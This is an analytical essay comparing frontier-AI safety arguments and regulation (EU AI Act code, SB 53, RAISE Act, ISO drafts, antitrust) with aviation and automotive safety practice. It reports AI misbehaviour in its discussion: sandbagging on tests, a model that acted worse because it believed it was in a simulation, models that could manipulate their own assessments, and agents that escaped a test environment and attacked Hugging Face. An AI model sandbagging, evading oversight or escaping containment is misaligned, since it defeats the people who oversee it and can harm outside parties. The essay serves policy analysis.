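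A week before that report appeared, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI isolated the model's test environments, paused internal work that did not meet the stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

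OpenAI tightened controls on Astra without proof that the model was capable enough to need them, because it could no longer rule this out. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as an aircraft regulator would. By December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, so its safety claim could no longer depend on keeping the model isolated.

### "The model lacks the capability to cause this harm"

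The inability argument is attractive because if a model can't help to make a weapon, it doesn't matter whether criminals get past its safeguards. The developer's evidence is usually that the model did badly in tests. To conclude from this that the model is safe, the developer has to assume that the tests cover the ways the harm could happen, that they draw out the model's full ability, that the model does not behave differently when tested, and that a model that scores below the threshold is too weak to cause the harm.

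Even good tests give less reassurance as models improve. Suppose a model that lacks the dangerous ability always fails the tests, while one that has it sometimes fails too. The chance that a model has the ability after failing is then:

| Experts' estimate before testing | Tests catch 90% of capable models | Tests catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |

A developer could therefore run the same tests on two generations of models and get the same result, but that result would justify much less confidence the second time.

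Developers start from a list of dangers they can foresee, so their tests may not cover every harm. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, lists three abilities that could each be enough to engineer a pathogen: practical knowledge of biology, skill at learning new things, and skill at planning and delegating. A test of biological knowledge might miss the other two. They also found that Anthropic promised in its March 2025 framework to make a compelling case that no unevaluated danger was substantial, but left out highly persuasive AI because it was poorly understood.

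The lists also differ between companies. OpenAI lists cyberattacks as a main category, while Anthropic's August report omits them from its core threats. Mowshowitz found the omission odd, though he understood the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify.

Tests may not draw out a model's full ability, since it may do much better with a well-written prompt, extra tools or several attempts. Although success in a test shows that the model has an ability, failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right method. Anthropic's public history of its framework (2026) includes an example from 2024, when the company admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low. It also admitted that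 it could not confidently predict how much a model might improve before the next tests, although its framework had called for a safety margin.

Better methods have since had the opposite problem. Models now do so well on some tests that a better model can't score noticeably higher. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August report on an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. The company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in capability. Assessments therefore rely more on human judgement. For instance, Anthropic relied heavily on evaluations by a small number of specialists when it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons.

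**Whether the model behaves differently when tested.** A model might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI listed this in 2025 as a subject for further research. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 argued that the model could not undermine its own assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. This is another inability argument, and it will weaken for the same reason as the first.

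There is direct evidence that a model's beliefs about being tested can affect what it does. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress quotes the company's account of an incident with Mythos 5. The model recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This was one of several incidents, the earliest of which went unnoticed for about three months. It shows that testers can't assume the model will act the same way in tests and in real use. It isn't an example of sandbagging, because the model behaved worse as a result of thinking it was in a test.

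Adding more tests does little to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Suppose each of three tests misses a capable model one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the model deliberately underperforms on all three, they will all miss it about one time in 20. The tests would fail together, as the programs did in the Knight and Leveson experiment, but here the common cause would be the model.

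Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In its example, a normal year multiplies effective computing by nine, so a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. This threshold is clearly defined, but it marks a very late stage. METR objected that serious danger could arrive sooner, and Anthropic itself says that earlier thresholds may be sensible.

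The company can also only roughly measure how far it is from the threshold. On a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the two most capable Mythos models then available scored 54.8% and 50.3%, and the unreleased model scored 62.8%. On a broader capability index, the unreleased model was only about a month's progress ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic had already said that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

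Developers can also change their thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to focus on whether a model could replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz thought this reasonable as a main scenario but worried that other routes would get less attention. He expects companies to redefine a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous without crossing one. This flexibility may improve decisions, but it makes calling a model "below the threshold" less informative.

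Some developers compare a new model with an earlier one instead of assessing whether it is safe in absolute terms. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on pre-release tests, Anthropic concluded that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable existing model. This approach saves work and is sound if the argument for the earlier model was good, but any mistake in that argument carries over to the new model.

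Once a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, it has to rely on safeguards. Anthropic made such a case for its stricter protections in 2025, citing real-time filters on conversations, later monitoring, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations for 11 months. Tests of how well a filter works can't detect this kind of failure.

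### The critics and the companies' replies

Collman and colleagues write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They reviewed five AI companies' safety frameworks, dated from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described how to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody had thought of. The companies also wrote as if their tests never missed a dangerous ability. Collman and colleagues asked for numerical estimates, even if these began as guesses, and pointed out that NASA publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure.

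Engineers could not measure whether aircraft software met its numerical target, which gives some reason to doubt numbers in safety arguments. An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would be even weaker evidence of safety. It would still be useful, because a company that thinks the risk is one in 100 and a regulator that thinks it is one in a million could otherwise both call it "low" without discovering that they disagree.

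Anthropic has since met part of this criticism. Its framework now requires the company to assess overall risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The company said the new reports would "quantify risk", though it expresses its main ratings in words. OpenAI responds to doubts about frameworks by citing its record, saying its own framework has guided it through earlier changes, including stronger safeguards for biology in 2025. Both replies show that the documents affect what companies do, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable.

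Safety engineers complain instead that AI researchers borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the engineering. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that most proposals focus on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want developers to identify hazards before training, record what they did about each one, and keep the case up to date until they retire the model.

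They also found basic errors, such as a published argument that supported a claim with test results but left out the reasoning that connected them. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to have a red team, whose job is to find faults, write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. They say that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But McDermid and colleagues think the idea might have "considerable merit" for advanced AI. Habli is an author of both papers, so safety engineers haven't settled which lessons to pass on.

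The strongest part of *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is its call to begin the safety argument earlier, and developers could act on it now by recording why they chose their training data and methods. The main gap would remain, because developers don't know which choices make a model safer the way an engine designer knows which choices make a blade less likely to break. The paper's sample argument has to use evidence such as a training method that cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would leave 1,000 cases to catch in a million tasks, and nobody knows whether a rate measured in tests applies elsewhere.

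Feakins and colleagues also note that ordinary risk calculations fail when the severity of harm is effectively infinite, because multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk. They point to the British principle of reducing risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This principle gives a developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards, but it does not settle whether a private company may accept the remaining risk on everyone else's behalf.

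### What carries over from cars and aircraft

In 2023 a grant-maker called for case studies of standards in other industries to inform AI standards, which led to several dozen studies. Some who welcomed the call especially wanted examples from fields where people hadn't known how to verify safety. A member of the committee writing European AI standards replied that disagreement need not stop a committee, because if its experts can't agree on how to verify a kind of system, the standard can offer no way for that system to comply. Flight software is a fair example of a field that had no known way to verify safety at the time, and the FAA accepted it anyway. How far frontier AI can follow that example depends on why it worked.

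An aircraft is designed for a limited range of uses. McDermid and colleagues stress that the same robot needs different protections in a care home and in a factory. ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a part without knowing which car it will go into, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is hard even for an electric motor, because engineers have to consider every arrangement of motors and wheels. A general AI model has a far wider range of possible uses. Developers can impose some limits. For example, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, blocks risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners. But users may get around such safeguards, whereas an aircraft's physical design limits what it can be used for.

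Service history is useful evidence about harms that would be common and visible. METR used it this way when it noted that nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field. It is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, or about a capability that no criminal has yet tried to use. Developers could learn more from near misses. McDermid and colleagues suggest recording an incident each time a safeguard has to act, much as UL 4600 uses leading indicators. If more attempts got past the first filter and were stopped by the second, developers would have warning before any harm occurred. The method works only if the second safeguard doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, and shared weaknesses are a particular danger when both use models trained on the same data.

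A developer's safety record soon goes out of date because AI models change so quickly. Between February and May 2026, Anthropic published risk or test reports on Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Waymo has the same problem when it updates its software, but its cars still do the same job on the same streets, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that the old one lacked entirely. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models, and reviewing a 186-page report could take about that long. If an ISO committee took its full 36 months to write a standard, several generations of models would come out before it finished.

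Aviation and car engineers start from agreed hazards, such as losing control of the aircraft or failing to brake. McDermid and colleagues point out that AI frameworks mostly list capabilities, which may be harmless or dangerous depending on the setting. An AI system that can acquire computers and copy itself could use them to search for signs of cancer or to attack a power grid. Feakins and colleagues ask who should decide which harms count, since some proposals consider only those that kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. SOTIF offers a partly useful precedent because it deals with systems that cause harm without malfunctioning, but it was written for cars, whose intended function is known.

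The **independent assessors** who check aircraft software or a UL 4600 safety case may work for the developer, so these older industries require less independence than they may appear to. METR published its disagreements with Anthropic, which told the public more than most assessments of driverless cars do. But METR reviewed one section of a report on a model already in use, and it could not have stopped the release. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. Its oversight trust can also request one but did not for the August report. The company calls outside review an experiment and says no well-established organisations exist to carry it out.

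The older industries have no good precedent for a system that may respond to being assessed. A brake performs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Human drivers perform better when watched, so results from a test track may not apply on the road, but researchers don't have to worry that the drivers will alter the results. Under Anthropic's framework, if AI systems do much of the research behind their own risk assessments and could manipulate it, analysts should consider whether much of the key evidence is suspect. They would need some evidence that the model could not have influenced, such as access records kept on separate systems, and would have to collect it before they had any reason to distrust the model.

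## Codes, laws and draft standards for frontier AI, 2024–2026

While developers were writing their own safety policies, the European Union made some of the same work a legal duty. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. Stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act left most of the detail to standards that did not yet exist.

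### A code in place of a standard

These duties began on 2 August 2025, when there was still no harmonised standard for them. A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of meeting an EU law. Until one exists, developers can rely on a code of practice:

| What the developer relies on | Legal effect | Available for general-purpose models in December 2026 |
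|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of compliance with the duties it covers | No |
| Code of practice | Accepted way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | Yes |
| The developer's own method | The developer must show the Commission that it is adequate | Yes |

The code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission web page, explains that independent experts prepared it and that signing is voluntary. The Commission and a board of member states judged it adequate. In aviation terms, it is an interim means of compliance.

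Its safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. A company that signs must write a safety framework. For each model, it must then identify the risks, always including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, normally using independent evaluators as well as its own staff. It compares the results with risk tiers it set beforehand, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

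The company chooses the tiers and how much risk to accept, so the code, like UL 4600, has no pass mark. It does set deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Even the administrative parts of the Code need interpreting. Commitment 8 requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provides a legal analysis of that one commitment, with a checklist.

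Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic is also on the Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it lost only one way of showing compliance.

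The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict market access and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

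The office has to judge whether each company's safety argument is sound, but it has little capacity to do so. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

### The Digital Omnibus and the late standards

A separate part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. The EU had no code to fall back on for these systems, and in July 2026 it postponed the duties that apply to them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus.

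| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for uses such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in the standards, alternative specifications and guidance, and in the national authorities meant to supervise companies. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date could make compliance much more expensive without enough benefit to justify it. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the standards are meant to turn legal requirements into concrete processes.

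The Commission first proposed a conditional delay. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the two dates in the table. Under the final law, the duties start on those dates whether or not the standards are ready. This is probably better, because companies on the standards committees could have gained time under the first plan by working slowly. But if the standards are late again, the EU would have to enforce the duties without them or postpone the duties a second time.

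The delay's effects will also last beyond the new deadline. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before then, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company could therefore launch a hiring system in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. This is one way late standards allow existing practice to become entrenched.

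The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and the code probably helps explain why. Experts could write it in about a year because they did not need the formal consensus of a standards body. The comparison with high-risk systems is imperfect, since far fewer companies make advanced models and one office in Brussels supervises them. It is still the best recent evidence that an interim document can keep a legal duty on schedule.

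### Where the ISO and European drafts stand

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act. The Commission asked for them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until that October. The bodies plan to adopt some international standards directly. Roberts and Ziosi report in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that the bodies found others inadequate for the Act, so companies may face different European and international standards.

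Most of the relevant international documents concern AI in general:

| Document | Standing | Subject and limits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Standard, 2022, under revision | Vocabulary; the revision adds terms for advanced AI |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Standard, 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risks, written before general-purpose models became widespread |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Standard, 2023 | How a company manages its AI work; contains no safety threshold for a model |
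| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, 2024 | Functional safety and AI; contains no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Technical specification, 2024 | Unwanted bias; not specific to language models |
| IEEE P3419 | Draft when Roberts and Ziosi wrote | Criteria for evaluating language models |

A developer such as Anthropic can truthfully say that it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate means that an auditor found that its AI management system met the standard, but it gives customers no evidence that a particular model can't help build a weapon.

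### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. They must also explain in the framework how they use national and international standards. The law doesn't name any, so a company can meet this requirement before the relevant standards exist.

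SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring a company to follow the framework it publishes. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a company can comply by setting itself weak rules and following them.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban, which was the only provision that would have made officials or courts decide whether a model was safe enough.

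NIST, the federal standards institute, issues voluntary guidance, including its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and a supplement on generative AI. To save time and let more people take part, it has also tried "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with outside contributors and passes to standards committees.

Congress had three main proposals before it in early December 2026, none of them yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to stop a dangerous model. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

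| Measure | What developers would have to do | Fixes methods of showing safety? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the code | Assess and reduce risks, report to the AI Office | Fixes the steps and some conditions for testing |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents | No |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reporting | No |
| NIST framework | Nothing; it is voluntary | No |
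| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Submit to federal oversight, but no binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | The regulator would have to decide what evidence suffices |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Admit government evaluators; accept liability for some unintended actions by models | Could limit how fast capabilities grow |

### Would fixed rules soon be out of date?

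Meta rejected the EU code, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews reported. Anthropic raised a different concern, about timing, when it proposed a transparency law in July 2025. It argued that rigid government standards would do harm because methods of evaluating models go out of date within months.

The evidence supports Anthropic's view of the pace. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write, while Anthropic's own most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements by August 2026. If a 2024 law had required a particular score on a particular test, it might now allow a dangerous model or block a harmless one.

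But this is an argument against writing specific tests and scores into rules. Developers can be required to report within days that a model has broken out of its test environment, or to explain why a release is acceptably safe, whichever tests are current. The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles work mostly this way. SB 53 and the EU code also avoid naming particular tests, so the argument gives little reason to oppose either.

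It also matters who would keep the rules current if governments did not. Companies can revise their own policies quickly, but those revisions can also loosen them.

### Standards for settled matters only

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people involved in AI standards, using fairness in language models as their case study. They concluded that bodies such as ISO should standardise "trailing-edge" matters, where practice is well established, and leave the "leading edge" to quicker organisations. These include industry consortia and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models.

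An ISO standard might, for example, require a developer to test its model for dangerous knowledge of biology before each release and to record who approved the result. A safety institute could publish the list of suitable tests and replace it every few months. The aviation committee that wrote DO-178C similarly kept the standard's core stable and put newer techniques in supplements.

The interviews give good reasons to doubt that ISO could do all the standards work itself. One participant estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. New members also reopened nearly settled questions, so attempts to include more people slowed the work further. Large technology companies can pay experts to work on standards full time, while volunteers from civil society struggle to find five hours a week.

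Some of the other reasons are specific to fairness. One interviewee observed that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain. Governments disagree much less about whether an engineered pandemic would be bad, although they may disagree about how much risk of one to accept. Roberts and Ziosi say their case study is not meant to represent all of advanced AI.

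Roberts and Ziosi's plan also depends on the quicker organisations writing good rules, which their own analysis gives reason to doubt. Companies readily agree on standards that make products work together, because every company gains, but they have much less reason to agree on strict standards for harms that fall on other people. One of the consortia Roberts and Ziosi mention, the Frontier Model Forum, belongs to the developers. Interviewees said that OpenAI, among others, was largely absent from the formal committees, so developers may put their expertise mainly into documents they control.

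Government institutes are a better choice for this work, though Roberts and Ziosi found that their links with standards bodies were weak. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests three groups through which they could work:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and like-minded countries | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
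| The United States and China, perhaps with others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries in ISO's AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

It is odd that the proposal assigns interpretability to the slowest and least expert group, since NIST had listed it among the subjects that still needed basic research. Incident plans look like a better place to start, because they are useful to countries that distrust each other and NIST already considered them ready for standards.

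### Company frameworks beside older risk standards

Other industries already have some settled standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk standards, such as ISO 31000, and with some standards from particular fields, such as medical devices.

| Subject | Company frameworks | Older risk standards |
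|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Specific risks from frontier AI | Any risk, described abstractly |
| Meaning of "risk" | Often left unstated | Defined |
| Thresholds | Usually capabilities, with little explanation of the choice | Criteria that the organisation must justify |
| Staff and money for the work | Mostly unclear | Management must provide enough |
| Testing by outsiders | Common, though its extent varies | Rare |
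| Reporting serious incidents | Included in some | Absent from the general standards |

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. Their most useful request is that companies connect each threshold to risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For example, suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. On average, one attack would succeed every 100 years. If a model raised each group's chance to 1 in 200, one would succeed every 20 years. If safeguards removed 90% of that increase, one would succeed about every 70 years.

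Nobody knows the true numbers, but writing down estimates would show that a capability threshold leaves out how many people would try, and that even good safeguards leave some added risk. A regulator could then dispute a specific assumption instead of the word "low".

Part of the case for borrowing from the older standards is that they have been, as Ziosi and colleagues describe them, tried and tested over decades in high-stakes industries. But long use does not show that a standard reduces accidents. The parts that help outsiders check an argument, such as stating what "risk" means, are worth adopting anyway. Requiring a developer to adopt a whole management system because it has been used for a long time would be harder to justify.

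The comparison also dates from October 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework, which illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to keep up with the companies' changes.

### The case for binding rules now

People who want immediate binding rules argue that voluntary promises have already failed and that serious harm could occur before the standards are ready. Uuk reports a related demand from November 2026, when civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act.

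An incident at OpenAI that July strengthens the argument. Its experimental agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had published a safety framework and signed the EU code. The incident shows that a developer with more safety policies than most could lose control of its models, though it doesn't prove that a law would have worked better. Competition also gives companies a reason to accept such risks. Anthropic has acknowledged this by making some of its promises depend on what its rivals do.

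Paul David's "narrow window" is another reason to act early, since companies will find it harder to change their designs and habits later. A duty to report incidents is a good early step because it doesn't commit anyone to a method and it provides information needed for a later standard.

The argument is weaker for rules that require approval. A law that requires adequate evidence before release depends on somebody being able to recognise it. A regulator with a few dozen staff might approve whatever the best-prepared company submits, or delay every company. The SAFE AI Act would give officials direct experience by placing evaluators inside companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

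A rule that applied only to releases would also miss much of the danger. The Hugging Face attack came from models under test, just as the crash in Tempe involved a test vehicle. Duties to contain and monitor models would therefore have to begin during development. Governments could reasonably impose these duties now, along with requirements for incident reports and a written safety argument, and wait for more evidence before setting thresholds.

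### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts may have to judge some of this conduct before any standard exists. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The suit relies on two areas of law much broader than SB 53, a law against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

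The state therefore doesn't need to show that OpenAI broke a technical standard. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies largely on what OpenAI allegedly knew and said. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively, removed safeguards for testing, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring.

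No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI's reply resembles a defence that everyone in the industry does the same. That may help if the question is what a reasonable developer would have done. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the company misled people, because a false assurance remains false even if competitors have the same fault. In the Toyota cases too, the plaintiffs used voluntary guidelines to criticise the engineering, while the criminal case depended on what the company had told the public.

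The number of incidents could matter for the same reason. According to the complaint, as Xinhua reports it, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state will still have to show that the failure to disclose the rest misled anyone. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the complaint says OpenAI has refused to give details of all of them.

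The law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers, the total would be $5 billion. The court orders that California wants may matter more than the penalties. A judge who orders OpenAI to end the nuisance will have to decide what counts as adequate containment, and other developers may treat that decision as a standard even though no committee has examined it. OpenAI's own repairs, including more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access, would be an obvious starting point.

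Suing companies over their promises could also lead them to promise less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they can still make it vague. A binding minimum would give them less to gain from being vague.

### Whether competitors may agree on safety

Until standards exist, developers could try agreeing among themselves, for instance to delay models that none of them can yet contain. In the United States this could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that executives who publicly backed a slowdown had in effect made an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

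Public statements in favour of a slowdown are weak evidence of an agreement, since each executive could hold that view independently. An agreement to delay products would carry much more legal risk, even with a good motive, because US courts would not simply accept that less competition was safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

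The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If they only share descriptions of failed safeguards, each company is still free to decide when to release a model. A common test also leaves that decision mostly to each company, unless they agree to withhold every model that fails. American law gives standards bodies some protection when they follow open and balanced procedures, but does not extend it to the companies that take part.

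Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded to the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing incident reports and test methods, but it would be a weak basis for a joint pause because a private plaintiff could still sue.

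History justifies some of this suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement on safety measures can likewise become an agreement not to exceed them. Public supervision reduces that danger. For example, the companies that signed the EU code coordinate how they apply it in a task force that the AI Office chairs. A government that wants all developers to delay a dangerous model can also order the delay by law, so that the companies need no agreement with one another.
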